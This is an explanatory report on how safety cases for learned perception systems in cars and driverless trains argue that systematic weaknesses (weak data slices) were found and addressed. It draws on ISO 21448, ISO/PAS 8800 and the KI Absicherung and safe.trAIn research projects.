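# Safety-case arguments that systematic weaknesses of a learned model were found and addressed

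## What a safety case must show about systematic weaknesses

A safety case, also called an assurance case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power have long written them. Developers of automated vehicles now write them for perception systems that learn from example images instead of following hand-written rules. Such systems can have systematic weaknesses. For example, a pedestrian detector may work well for most people but badly for a recognisable group. Developers therefore search their test data for such groups, correct what they can, and present the search as evidence of safety. The strength of that evidence depends as much on which weaknesses the search could have found as on which ones it did find.

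### A good average and one bad slice

A hypothetical detector misses 2,000 of the 100,000 labelled pedestrians in its developer's test, or 2%. The test includes 1,000 people in dark coats at dusk, and the detector misses 300 of them, or 30%. It misses 1,700 of the other 99,000, or about 1.7%. Someone who sees only the overall miss rate cannot tell this detector from one that misses 2% of every group, and completely fixing the dark-coat problem would lower the overall rate only from 2% to 1.7%.

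The gap widens once each person appears in several camera frames. If the car fails to brake only when the detector misses the same pedestrian in three consecutive frames, and the misses are independent, the chance of failure is 8 in a million at a 2% miss rate and 27,000 in a million at 30%. Averaged over all pedestrians, the chance is about 275 in a million, some 34 times the figure calculated from the 2% average. Independence is also an optimistic assumption, because the person wears the same coat in every frame.

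A slice is a subset of the data, such as these 1,000 people, whose members share a describable property. It is a weak slice if the model's error rate on it is markedly above the model's average. A systematic weakness shows up in test data as a weak slice. Developers usually form slices from metadata, which are labels that describe each test object or image, such as age, clothing or lighting. Isolating the dark-coat slice requires labels for both clothing and lighting. If 10,000 of the pedestrians appear at dusk, a developer who sorts by lighting alone sees a miss rate of about 4.5% there, which could be mistaken for the usual difficulty of detecting people in poor light. Without a clothing label, the developer can't isolate the slice by sorting on metadata. Slice discovery, the automatic search for weak slices, can also work without such labels, by grouping images that look alike in a neural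 network's internal representation.

Whether the slice matters for safety depends on the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the designers intend the system to operate. If the ODD ends one hour before sunset, the detector still has its weakness, but the car should never drive in the conditions that expose it.

### How a safety case divides a claim

*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) quotes the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1, which defines an assurance case as an auditable artefact that contains systematic argumentation, the underlying evidence and the explicit assumptions. The assumptions deserve as much attention as the evidence. Rasmus Adler and Michael Kläs, writing for KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardization, use a household example to show how such an argument is built. The claim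 that a product is safe rests on the premise that its makers have controlled the electrical hazard. That premise becomes a claim in turn, which rests on the power cable being undamaged, and so on down to adequate insulation. Claims that are not broken down further must be supported by evidence. Some steps hold only under an assumption, such as that the user is experienced.

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way to draw such an argument as a tree. In the account of Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, a goal node holds a claim, a strategy node gives the way of dividing it, and a solution node holds evidence, while context and assumption nodes carry supporting information. A small tree for the invented detector might read:

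- Goal 1: The detector is acceptably safe for emergency braking in town traffic, by day and at dusk.
  - Context: the written description of the ODD.
  - Strategy: argue separately about the average and about slices.
  - Goal 2: Within the ODD, the detector misses at most 2% of pedestrians.
    - Solution: the test report on 100,000 pedestrians.
  - Goal 3: Within the ODD, the detector's miss rate exceeds 5% on no slice.
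    - Assumption: the metadata cover every property on which the detector's errors depend.
    - Solution: the report of the slice search.

The dark-coat slice in the report makes Goal 3 false, so the developer has to change something. If the developer retrains the detector and a new search finds no slice above 5%, Goal 3 is no longer refuted. But Goal 3 is a claim about every slice, and the report covers only the slices that the developer examined, so the safety case relies on the assumption to cover the rest.

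Salay and colleagues follow the computer scientist John Rushby's proposal that the inner steps of a safety case should be deductive, so that the sub-claims strictly entail the claim above them. Under his proposal, any generalising from test results should happen only at the bottom, where evidence directly supports a claim. This makes the weak step easy to locate but does not strengthen it, so any doubt about Goal 3 passes up the tree to Goal 1 undiminished.

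*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) observes that a classical safety case could rely on a precise specification and a complete hazard analysis, whereas developers discover a trained model's capabilities after training. The paper is mainly about generative AI, but the point also applies to a pedestrian detector, because its developers don't write down what a pedestrian looks like.

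### Known and unknown hazardous scenarios in ISO 21448

The car industry's standard for functional safety, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions such as a broken wire or a programming error. The detector that misses dark coats may have neither, yet the car still fails to brake. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers this kind of hazard. In its terms, the detector has a performance insufficiency, dark coats at dusk are the triggering condition that activates it, and the failure to brake is the hazardous behaviour. In ISO's own example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes unnecessarily on the highway.

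ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they lead to hazardous behaviour and whether the developers know of them. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) describes what developers must do about the two hazardous groups. For known hazardous scenarios, they must evaluate the risk explicitly and modify the function until the probability of hazardous behaviour is acceptable. For unknown ones, they must show, with the help of statistical testing, that the residual risk "meets the acceptance criteria with sufficient confidence". An acceptance criterion could be one accident per set number of kilometres. To argue that the system meets it, developers set a validation target, such as an endurance run of a given number of hours without hazardous behaviour.

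A successful slice search turns an unknown hazardous scenario into a known one. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency braking system, describes the same change for any unknown hazardous scenario found during validation. The car becomes safer only once the weakness behind the scenario is repaired.

The number of weaknesses found does not measure progress either. Reichenbächer and colleagues stress that the size of each group in the scheme represents a number of scenarios, not risk, which also depends on how often a scenario occurs and how severe the harm is. A developer who repairs twenty weak slices, each containing one pedestrian in a million, does far less for safety than one who repairs the dark-coat slice, which contains one in a hundred. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a literature review, adds that ISO 21448 provides no metric for the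 number of hazardous scenarios or their probability of occurrence. It suggests sixteen methods for evaluating residual risk instead.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires for AI

ISO 21448 applies to sensing and decision functions whether or not they learn. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (December 2024), was written specifically for AI in road vehicles. It is a Publicly Available Specification (PAS), which has less standing than a full International Standard. Its introduction acknowledges that it cannot give detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low residual risk, because AI has too many uses and changes too fast. It therefore concentrates on principles for an assurance argument that each project must make for itself.

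Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a guide for the British standards body BSI, lists several requirements that bear directly on weak slices, alongside a worked example. If an AI system fulfils its safety requirements for only a limited part of its input space, the developers must report this to the team responsible for the surrounding system. They must also list the known insufficiencies and the parts of the input space each belongs to, which is close to a list of weak slices. Verification must provide evidence that the system meets its safety requirements and evidence for "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality and properties". The reporting requirements cover known weaknesses, and only the requirement for confidence extends to undiscovered ones.

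Hawkins's example is a stop-sign detector that must reach a mean average precision (a combined score for finding, classifying and locating signs) of at least 0.90. It must do so across stated ranges of six features: rain, fog, glare angle, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. This is a strict requirement on slices. The features have 4, 4, 4, 3, 3 and 3 levels, which makes 1,728 combinations, and the data must represent every viable one. The original data set has about 52,000 images in 43 sign classes, or roughly 1,200 per class. That is less than one image per combination and class, even before the developers set images aside for testing. Not all combinations are viable, and Hawkins fills gaps with synthetic images, but coverage is thin even for the features the developers named. The scheme would not cover a weakness tied to any other feature, such as a red advertising board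 behind the sign.

Both documents are under revision. ISO marked the 2024 specification for revision on 10 February 2026 and has abandoned an earlier plan to replace it with another specification, in two parts. On 7 October 2026 the responsible committee registered two projects for a full International Standard. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* covers definitions and concepts, and ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* covers general requirements that later parts can refine for machine learning. A second edition of ISO 21448 reached the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026, according to the project entry for ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*. For now, developers can apply only the 2022 and 2024 editions.

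### Four claims

A safety case that relies on a search for weak slices needs to establish four things:

1. The search was capable of finding the weaknesses that matter.
2. The developers recorded its findings and judged the risk of each.
3. They removed or bounded every weakness that they judged unacceptable.
4. What may remain undiscovered is tolerable.

These four claims were written for this report as a way to compare safety cases. They are not taken from a standard, but each has a counterpart in the requirements above.

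Capability consists of coverage and search sensitivity. Coverage is the share of a stated space of conditions that the search or the test data examined. Search sensitivity is the probability that the search finds a weakness of a given kind if it exists. A search can cover a condition completely and still have no sensitivity to a weakness in it. For example, a developer who sorts the invented data by lighting alone covers dusk completely but misses the weakness, recording no finding because the 4.5% miss rate is below the 5% limit in Goal 3.

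*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) applies ISO/PAS 8800 to a battery-charge estimator and gives a usable sequence for handling findings. When a test reveals an AI error, the developers evaluate its effect on safety, look for the root cause in the safety requirements, the data or the model design, and then define measures to prevent, detect or control it. For the dark coats, prevention might mean more training images of people wearing them. If a weakness stays in the model, developers can still bound it by narrowing the ODD or by adding a monitor, a simpler component that overrides the learned component's output when that output is unsafe. According to Skoglund and colleagues, the learned component keeps part of the safety responsibility unless the monitor can intervene in all of that component's failure modes. For example, a radar that reacts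 to pedestrians in general bounds the dark-coat weakness only if it works at dusk and reacts to the people the camera misses.

Checking the claims one by one and adding up the results would be a mistake. A search that cannot detect weaknesses produces an empty list of findings, so recording, judgment and repair look perfect because there was nothing to record, judge or repair. The safety case then depends entirely on the claims about whether the search could find weaknesses and what remains undiscovered.

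### Finding and not finding

Let *e(s)* be the detector's true miss rate on slice *s* and *t* the highest tolerable rate. A weakness exists if *e(s) > t* for at least one slice, so one example is enough to prove it. If the true miss rate on dark coats at dusk were 2%, about 20 misses would be expected among 1,000 people, and chance would not explain 300. Small slices need more care. A slice of ten people with a true rate of 2% will show two or more misses about 1.6% of the time, so a developer who examines a thousand such slices should expect about 16 false alarms. Fresh data can distinguish these from real weaknesses.

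The claim that no weakness remains means that *e(s) ≤ t* for every slice. Slices that pass the test support this claim but can't prove it while others remain untested. With twenty yes-or-no labels, a slice can require, exclude or ignore each label, which gives 3 to the power of 20 possible slices, about 3.5 billion. Even counting only the combinations that specify all twenty labels, there are 1,048,576, so a test set of 100,000 people has no examples for more than nine-tenths of those combinations. These counts also leave out any property that nobody labelled.

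Mathematical proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once. Hawkins uses a method that combines testing with formal verification, and reports that the chosen stop-sign model keeps its required score up to a haze level of 0.5. But this result concerns one kind of disturbance applied to existing images, so it does not cover every foggy street. Schnitzer and colleagues consider a guarantee for every operational situation impossible, because developers do not set a network's parameters directly and cannot follow its decisions. They also judge that a conservative statistical test would need an impractical number of samples.

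Neither ISO 21448 nor ISO/PAS 8800 requires such a guarantee. Both refer to confidence, and a search that finds no weaknesses can add to confidence, depending on how likely it was to find a weakness if one existed. Developers must make their own argument that the slices they examined justify sufficient confidence. The German research project KI Absicherung did this for pedestrian detection, one insufficiency at a time.

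## KI Absicherung: arguing one insufficiency at a time

KI Absicherung (roughly, "safeguarding AI") ran from July 2019 to June 2022. Volkswagen led the project, with the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS as deputy. *Towards Safe AI for Automated Driving* (Hüger, 2021) lists 24 partners, including carmakers, suppliers and universities, and a budget of €41 million, of which the German government paid €19.2 million. The partners all worked on pedestrian detection and generated street scenes by computer to train and test their networks. They studied about 80 mechanisms, which are techniques for measuring or reducing a weakness in a network. One mechanism trains the network on deliberately manipulated images, and another uses heat maps to check which parts of an image the network relied on.

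### From a safety goal to a test result

*An Integrated Approach to a Safety Argumentation for AI-Based Perception Functions* (Mock, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) describes the project's approach as risk-based. The developers start from a safety goal, such as not hitting pedestrians, and derive requirements for the detector. They then ask which properties of neural networks could stop the detector from meeting those requirements. The project called these properties safety concerns. For each concern, the developers choose a countermeasure and a metric that shows whether it works, and the measured result becomes evidence in the safety case.

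Hüger works through the chain for brittleness, the tendency of a network to fail when an image changes slightly. The requirement is that the detector keeps performing under reasonable disturbances, which the developers derive from the ODD, the data and the sensor specifications. The metric is performance on corrupted images. One countermeasure is AugMix, which trains the network on mixtures of altered versions of each image. The project tested AugMix on 14 kinds of corruption not seen in training.

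*Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD* (Schwalbe, 2023) lists twelve concerns from the project, including brittleness, unreliable confidence information, poor labelling, unrepresentative data and unknown behaviour in rare critical situations. A weak slice is a symptom that several of these concerns could produce, so the list does not name it separately. The invented detector from the opening example, which misses 30% of people in dark coats at dusk, may have been trained on too few images of such people, or on images in which the labellers overlooked them. More training images would help in the first case and better labels in the second, so developers who find the slice do not yet know which link of the chain to work on.

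The project only managed to connect the concerns to the safety requirements in its final months. *Schlussbericht KI-Absicherung* (Nagel, 2022), the final report of the supplier Valeo, describes a solution based on loss scenarios. Each scenario lists the causal factors, a triggering event and the possible consequences, and the developers derive a requirement from it. In the dark-coat example, the triggering event is a person wearing one at dusk, and the consequence is that the car does not brake. A slice search can find the triggering event, but the developers have to investigate the causal factors separately.

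### A template with three goals

The project's template for arguing about insufficiencies dates from its first year or so. Schwalbe, Knie and colleagues (2020), in *Structuring the Safety Argumentation for Deep Neural Network Based Perception*, set out to argue the "sufficient absence of risk" from four insufficiencies of deep neural networks: their black-box nature, simple performance problems, incorrect internal logic and instability. The black-box nature makes a network hard to inspect but does not itself make it miss a pedestrian. The other three can, and each has its own goal:

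- Goal 1: The network performs safely on an approximation of the target domain.
  - Strategy: argue over all relevant attributes and combinations of attributes.
- Goal 2: The network applies the logic that this approximation assumes.
  - Sub-goal: the concepts it uses are relevant to the task.
  - Sub-goal: it applies correct logic to them.
- Goal 3: The network is stable under the relevant kinds of disturbance.
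  - Strategy: argue separately about adversarial attacks, changes to the sensor setup and realistic noise.

The approximation in Goal 1 describes the target domain by attributes that people can name, such as age, occlusion and weather. Most weak slices fall under this goal, and its strategy amounts to a slice search. There are so many possible slices that developers have to judge which attributes are relevant. If they wrongly leave out clothing, for example, the test results won't show the mistake.

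Goal 2 covers weaknesses that a search by attributes could easily miss. Schwalbe's doctoral thesis, *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance* (2022), which reprints and explains the template, gives the example of a network that does not associate heads with persons. The network would miss a person whose head is clearly visible but whose body is hidden behind an obstacle. Sorting by degree of occlusion could hide this fault, just as sorting by lighting alone hides the weakness involving dark coats.

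The thesis also defines an insufficiency much like a weak slice, but more strictly. The definition starts from a reference distribution, a mix of inputs on which the network should perform well. Each insufficiency is associated with another mix of inputs. Performance on a test set drawn from that mix must be considerably worse than on the reference distribution, and the insufficiency must cause the additional errors. The dark-coat slice meets the first condition. To show that it meets the second, the developers would have to rule out other explanations, such as people in dark coats happening to stand further from the camera. Schwalbe concedes that developers usually cannot trace single errors back to training decisions, so the thesis sorts insufficiencies by the kind of data that triggers them.

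Schwalbe and colleagues conclude that testing alone cannot give sufficient confidence. Streets contain many rare scenes and change over time, and a network's decisions may depend on features no human would think to name. It is also unclear how far a good result on one image extends to similar images. Retraining can damage a network's existing abilities, so they recommend repeating the tests that earlier versions failed.

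Retraining can introduce new weaknesses, so developers who claim to have removed one have to repeat the whole search. Once they retrain the detector on more dark coats, all their earlier slice results apply only to the old network. Repeating only the dark-coat test would show that the known weakness is gone, but not whether the detector now misses children or people with umbrellas more often. The template also calls for evidence from how the network was created and from protective mechanisms in the surrounding system, so that the safety case does not rest on tests alone.

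Addressing every insufficiency on a list does not show that the list is complete. The thesis bases confidence in its list on a thorough literature review and a systematic classification of insufficiencies. This is reasonable for known types of failure, but it gives developers no threshold for deciding when they have examined enough attributes or reduced a concern far enough.

### Four categories of evidence

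The project's researchers later sorted evidence by what it contributes to the safety case:

1. *Residual failure rates* are direct estimates of performance, such as the share of pedestrians missed.
2. *Evaluation of insufficiencies* tests for particular faults, such as brittleness or poor generalisation.
3. *Design-time controls* are measures taken during development, and the evidence concerns how effective they were.
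4. *Operation-time controls* work while the car is driving, and the evidence again concerns their effectiveness.

The researchers doubted that failure rates would be statistically meaningful by themselves, since a network can react abruptly to small changes in its input and developers can test only a limited number of images. Developers therefore need other evidence to justify extending the measured rate to the whole input space. An evaluation of insufficiencies can also undermine that justification. The dark-coat finding shows that the invented detector's 2% average failure rate depends on how many dark coats the test included. If the car operates in a town where dark coats are five times as common at dusk, that average is too low.

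Slice analysis could belong to any of the first three categories. The researchers think a report on failure rates should include the rates for specific classes of error and an analysis of their causes. A weak slice also indicates an insufficiency. But the researchers presented their own tool for finding systematic weaknesses, a visual analytics program like ScrutinAI, as a design-time control.

The classification affects what the developers have to prove. Evidence for a design-time control can be qualitative, because the researchers accepted that its effect on performance often can't be measured directly. Developers may instead use metrics to show how rigorously they applied the control. They could report, for example, that two analysts spent three weeks with the tool and examined forty attributes, which supports a claim that the team looked for weaknesses. But if the safety case uses the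 same search to argue that no serious weakness remains, the search counts as evaluating an insufficiency, and the developers must show that it would probably have found one. Schwalbe requires more generally that any method used to produce evidence be appropriate, correctly applied and "known to work".

Operation-time controls can limit the harm from weaknesses that the search missed. The researchers' two examples are out-of-distribution detection, which flags inputs unlike the training data, and uncertainty estimation. A common way to estimate uncertainty is Monte Carlo dropout, in which the network processes the same image several times with different parts randomly switched off. If the answers vary widely, the system treats the result with caution. Either control could miss the dark coats. The training data may contain enough of them that out-of-distribution detection doesn't flag the image,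 and the network may miss them so consistently that its answers barely vary. The developers would need to test the control on the weak slice itself, because good average performance could hide a gap in the control, as it did in the detector.

### Evidence workstreams

Few people knew both the machine-learning mechanisms and what a safety argument needed, so the project brought machine-learning specialists and safety engineers together in evidence workstreams with four roles. The method developer implements a countermeasure and defines a metric for its effectiveness. The data engineer manages the data and estimates its coverage. The test engineer specifies the tests, and the safety engineer checks whether the results are valid evidence for the safety case.

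The team starts from a catalogue of possible measures and ranks those that address a given insufficiency. Before anyone implements the chosen measures, the test engineer designs a test of their effectiveness, and the data engineer checks whether there are enough data for a statistically significant result. If a measure works, the team adds it to the system and adds its test results to the safety case. If not, the team combines it with others or picks a new one. If weaknesses remain, the team may revise the requirements or add components to the system.

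For each mechanism, the team also drew what Hüger calls a "Mini-GSN", a small argument that could later become part of the overall safety case. According to Nagel, the partners held workshops on single mechanisms from June 2020, each with a "safety buddy" who helped the developers work out how the mechanism contributed to safety. In 2021 they switched to workstreams, which examined several mechanisms that addressed the same concern.

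Valeo provided the safety buddy for the brittleness workstream, and its engineers wrote an argument that they could reuse for different disturbances. The argument is based on a comparison of a network's performance on clean images and on artificially disturbed copies. The engineers applied it to bright sunlight, random noise and motion blur, using a basic network and one trained with AugMix. A companion argument about development contained the claim that each training method increased robustness and that any negative side effects were negligible.

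The claim about side effects is the most demanding part for anyone concerned with weak slices, because a method can improve the average score on noisy images and still make the detector worse for one group of people. A developer who compares only averages before and after training would miss the decline. To support the claim properly, the team would have to repeat the slice search on both networks.

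Nagel reports that the partners left some fragments out of the overall argument. They omitted the one for a mechanism called Meta LRP because they had no experimental evidence that the concept was feasible. They also omitted their first worked example, on objects misclassified because of pixels outside their bounding box, because it was too simplified and specific and concerned a monitor instead of the pedestrian detector. These decisions count in the project's favour, since a neat diagram can make an untested idea look established. They also show that the parts of the overall argument were at different stages of maturity. Even a complete set of fragments would show only that particular measures reduce particular insufficiencies, so the safety case would still need a separate argument about what remains.

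### The cyclists in the scatterplot

The researchers demonstrated their visual analytics tool on a network that marks the pixels showing pedestrians. The tool lists every image and every pedestrian in a table, with properties such as brightness, size, position and detection quality. It measures quality by intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the prediction and the correct label divided by the total area they cover together. IoU ranges from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match).

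An analyst plotted each pedestrian's size in the image against IoU. Larger pedestrians generally had better scores, but some large ones scored poorly. The analyst drew a box around these points and opened the corresponding images. Some showed people riding bicycles, which suggested that the network might not detect cyclists well enough.

The weakness on cyclists is still only a hypothesis. The analyst selected cases because the network had done badly on them, so the selection can't show how often it does badly on cyclists. Suppose the box contained 40 people, 15 of them on bicycles. Those 15 failures would be 1% of the large cyclists if the test data had 1,500 of them, but half if it had only 30. The next step is to label all cyclists and compare their scores with those of people on foot at a similar size, preferably in fresh data.

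The finding gives some support to the claim that the search was capable. The analyst was looking at size and noticed bicycles, so the tool can reveal a property that was on neither axis. But one suggestive result is not enough to estimate the search's sensitivity. The analyst would probably have missed cyclists far from the camera in this plot, because small figures tend to score low anyway. The researchers named two obstacles: there is more test data than a person can take in, and performance mostly depends on combinations of properties rather than single ones.

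The analyst can record the finding but can't yet judge it. Judging it would require an error rate, an estimate of how often the car meets cyclists, and a decision on whether cyclists count as pedestrians. The researchers wanted a safety contract to settle such questions in advance. The contract states what the detector guarantees, including who counts as a pedestrian and at what distance and degree of occlusion, and what it assumes about the rest of the system. If the contract excludes cyclists, another component must detect them.

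The example ends before any repair, so it does not support the claim that the developers removed or bounded the weakness. It also does not help show that the remaining weaknesses are tolerable. If anything, finding a weakness in a simple plot of size against quality should make the developers suspect that there are others.

### A 95% target and an equal spread of errors

The contract also needs a numerical criterion for when the detector is good enough. The researchers' sample criterion requires a remaining accuracy rate of 95% and that "residual errors are distributed equally across all scenarios". The remaining accuracy rate is the share of inputs for which the network makes a correct detection with a confidence above a set threshold, such as 70%. The criterion is meant to make it sufficiently unlikely that both the network and the components that check it, which also use radar and lidar,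 overlook the same pedestrian.

If the invented detector detects 2,500 pedestrians with too little confidence, on top of the 2,000 it misses, its remaining accuracy rate is 95.5%, which meets the 95% target. The rate is at most 70% for people in dark coats at dusk, but they are too few to pull the overall rate below 95%, so only the condition of equal spread can make this detector fail.

That condition needs more exact wording before anyone can test it. If it means equal numbers of errors, scenarios with 1,000 and 10,000 pedestrians would meet it with 100 errors each, even though their error rates would be 10% and 1%. If it means equal error rates, a detector with 1% errors in daylight and 5% at dusk would fail, while one with 5% everywhere would pass, despite being no safer at dusk and worse by day. Measured rates would also differ by chance, causing false alarms as they do with small slices.

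A more useful version sets a ceiling of *t* on the error rate in every scenario. In the notation of the opening section, this is *e(s) ≤ t* for every *s*, the claim that no weak slice exists. The ceiling is much harder to prove than the 95% target because it needs evidence from every scenario, while a single test on a representative sample can support the target.

The amount of data this takes depends on how finely the developers divide the domain. Suppose the true error rate in a scenario is 5% and they want to show, at the usual 95% confidence level, that it is below 10%. To have a 90% chance of succeeding, they need about 260 pedestrians in that scenario. With 1,728 scenarios, the number of combinations in Hawkins's stop-sign example, that comes to about 450,000 labelled pedestrians. Coarser scenarios require less data but can leave more weaknesses undetected. For example, a single scenario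 for dusk would meet a 5% limit on missed pedestrians even with the dark-coat weakness still present.

The condition is still reasonable. Suppose the network misses 5% of pedestrians on average but 30% of those in dark coats, and the other components independently overlook 1% of the pedestrians it misses. The whole system then fails to detect 5 in 10,000 pedestrians on average, but 30 in 10,000 of those in dark coats, so a calculation based on the average would understate their risk by a factor of six. The researchers offered the criterion as an illustration and said that its parameters must be based on a detailed understanding of both the network and the components around it. But a safety case that adopts the criterion should treat the equal-spread condition as a separate claim with its own evidence.

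### What the project left open

The researchers concluded that developers can build a convincing assurance case for a learned detector if the design of the whole system explicitly allows for the network's insufficiencies and the developers can determine the residual failures with sufficient confidence. The developers would then have to define an acceptable residual risk that society and the law would support, which the researchers called an open challenge. The researchers also left open how to weigh qualitative evidence against measurements and how to derive evidence from coverage of the ODD.

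Nagel describes a related problem with training data. Valeo's engineers wanted the data to follow the real distribution of conditions while still containing enough rare cases, but in late 2020 they did not know how to balance overall performance against those cases. By the end of 2021 they had an argument pattern that required basic coverage up to a threshold and an appropriate balance between common and rare conditions. The pattern specifies what developers must justify, but someone still has to choose the threshold and the balance. That choice largely determines whether a slice such as dark coats at dusk has enough examples for a search to find it.

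Fraunhofer IAIS's *Safe AI for autonomous driving*, published as the project ended in June 2022, describes the project's central achievement as an industry consensus on how to build an evidence-based safety argument. The partners planned to take their results to the ISO/PAS 8800 committee and to ASAM, a standards association for the car industry. The consensus did not establish that any particular detector was safe enough for the road.

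The successor project, Safe AI Engineering, runs from March 2025 to February 2028. According to Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe AI Engineering*, it again has 24 partners and has a budget of €34.5 million. It still studies pedestrian detection, now in three use cases of increasing complexity. It covers the whole life of an AI function, including monitoring after deployment, and applies ISO/PAS 8800, which did not exist during the earlier project. DLR's *Project Safe AI Engineering* adds that the partners want to standardise training and validation data so that developers can use them more cheaply and for longer. IAA TRANSPORTATION's *Expert Event* announced the partners' public event, "Are we Ready for Safe AI in Real-World Use?", for 16 September 2026 in Hannover.

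Two papers on sufficient confidence that the project funded appeared in May 2026. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* addresses how to assess confidence numerically across the parts of an argument. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* addresses how to revise that confidence while the system operates. Subjective logic divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one. This suits a search that found no weaknesses, because a developer can assign most of the weight to uncertainty rather than belief. The calculation still needs an input that reflects how likely the search was to find a weakness, which logic alone cannot supply.

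Other researchers kept working with the concerns themselves. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) presents them as a way to structure the whole safety effort and stresses that they fit ISO 21448 well. The German rail project safe.trAIn later built its safety argument for driverless trains from a similar list of concerns.

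## safe.trAIn: arguing from a list of AI safety concerns

The safe.trAIn project ran from January 2022 to March 2025 and dealt with driverless regional trains. Driverless metros have run for years on closed tracks, but a regional train crosses open country, where people, cars or fallen trees may block its way. A technical system therefore has to take over the driver's job of watching the line. Siemens AG led the project. Its partners included Siemens Mobility, two Fraunhofer institutes and three TÜV organisations, which inspect and certify technical systems in Germany.

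*Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, the final report of Siemens Mobility by Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß, explains that the partners wanted to show in principle how to build a safety case, using a prototype that detects people and large objects on the track. They never aimed for a complete one. The partners reviewed more than 80 standards, drafts and other documents, and found that most lacked the practical experience to support clear recommendations. By Meller and colleagues' account, the rail software standard EN 50716 advises against using AI. The partners therefore kept the structure of a conventional rail safety case and added their own method for the learned components, the Landscape of AI Safety Concerns.

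### A target of 1%

The partners decided that the system may miss at most 1% of the hazardous obstacles it meets. They set a limit per encounter because a regional train meets such an obstacle less than once a year. The limit corresponds to safety integrity level 2 on a scale of four and matches a 1993 estimate of how often human drivers make mistakes. But the human benchmark is disputed. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) cites an accident analysis suggesting that drivers can avoid only 30% of collisions even in good visibility.

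The target is an average, like the 2% miss rate of the invented pedestrian detector, so the system could meet it and still miss many of the people lying on the track. The result also depends on the mix of obstacles in the test. If the system detected all of 299 independent test obstacles, its developers could say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of obstacles in that mix. Because real encounters are rare, the partners staged them with dummies on a railway site in Berlin and added synthetic scenes. They therefore had to choose how many dummies would be lying down.

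### From a concern to a true-or-false test

Schnitzer and colleagues define AI safety concerns as "AI-specific, underlying issues that may negatively impact the safety of a system". Their method has four steps:

1. A team of AI specialists, safety engineers and rail experts lists the relevant concerns. It starts from published lists, drops any concern that does not apply and adds new ones.
2. The team breaks each concern down into goals for the particular use. Robustness against fog matters for a train, for example, but hardly for a vehicle inside a factory.
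3. For each goal, the team sets at least one verifiable requirement, a true-or-false test of whether the evidence is sufficient.
4. The developers apply metrics and countermeasures at the appropriate stages of development and operation. If the system fails a requirement, they improve it and measure again until it passes.

The team records the result in a table. Each row links a concern to a life-cycle stage, a requirement, a metric and a component, so an engineer or auditor can filter the table for everything due at one stage.

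The safe.trAIn list has 22 concerns. In *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) number inaccurate data labels 9, problems with synthetic data 12 and lack of robustness 17. In the earlier case study by Schnitzer and colleagues, the identifiers of the goals for these three concerns begin with 1, 2 and 3. Names are therefore more reliable than numbers for matching concerns across the publications.

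A requirement with a true-or-false answer is easy to check but can still be weak. For example, one requirement is that a human inspector has reviewed more than *x*% of the data labels. If *x* = 9 and inspectors check and correct 10% of the labels, the developers pass, however many errors remain in the other 90%. Schnitzer and colleagues leave such thresholds to the expert team, because the effect of one component's score on the safety of the whole train is often unclear. They warn that fixed thresholds can create a false sense of confidence.

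### One branch in full: lack of robustness

The case study concerns the track detector, which marks every pixel of a camera image as track or not track. The train needs this information to judge whether an object is in its path. The branch for lack of robustness looks like this:

- Concern: lack of robustness.
  - Goal 3.1: Robustness against adversarial attacks is not relevant for this use.
    - Requirement: a team with expertise in safety, AI and rail approves a written argument for this.
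    - Evidence: the written argument.
  - Goal 3.2: The track detector is sufficiently robust against the adverse conditions specified in the ODD.
    - Requirement: *PI(D<sub>i</sub>) ≥ v<sub>i</sub>* for every condition *i*.
    - Evidence: test results on images that simulate each condition.
  - Goal 3.3: A counterfactual analysis has shown no unknown weaknesses in robustness.
    - Requirement: *PI(D<sub>cf</sub>) ≥ v<sub>cf</sub>*.
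    - Evidence: test results on the images produced by that analysis.

*PI(D)* is the detector's performance on a data set *D*, for example its mean IoU, and *v* is a threshold set in advance.

An adversarial attack is a deliberate manipulation of the input, such as a pattern designed to confuse the network. Schnitzer and colleagues exclude such attacks because the project's risk analysis rated their likelihood as negligible, and because researchers still disagree about whether testing and hardening a network against them helps. This part of the branch therefore relies on expert judgement, without any measurement.

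For Goal 3.2, the team derives a list of conditions from the ODD: sensor noise, poor lighting, dust or droplets on the lens, bad weather, partial occlusion and geometrical changes to the image. Real images of these conditions are scarce, so it alters existing ones, for instance by reducing their brightness. Each condition has its own threshold, which depends on how likely and how severe it is. This slice test, with six slices chosen in advance, is stricter than a single overall average.

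Each slice's score is still an average, so a good score on darkened images could hide a bad one on darkened images of junctions. The requirement also doesn't cover combinations of conditions, such as droplets on the lens at dusk, unless the team lists each combination as a separate condition.

Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot easily show that their list of conditions is complete, so they add Goal 3.3, which calls for a search for unknown conditions that worsen the detector's performance. They call this search counterfactual analysis, and its purpose is similar to that of slice discovery.

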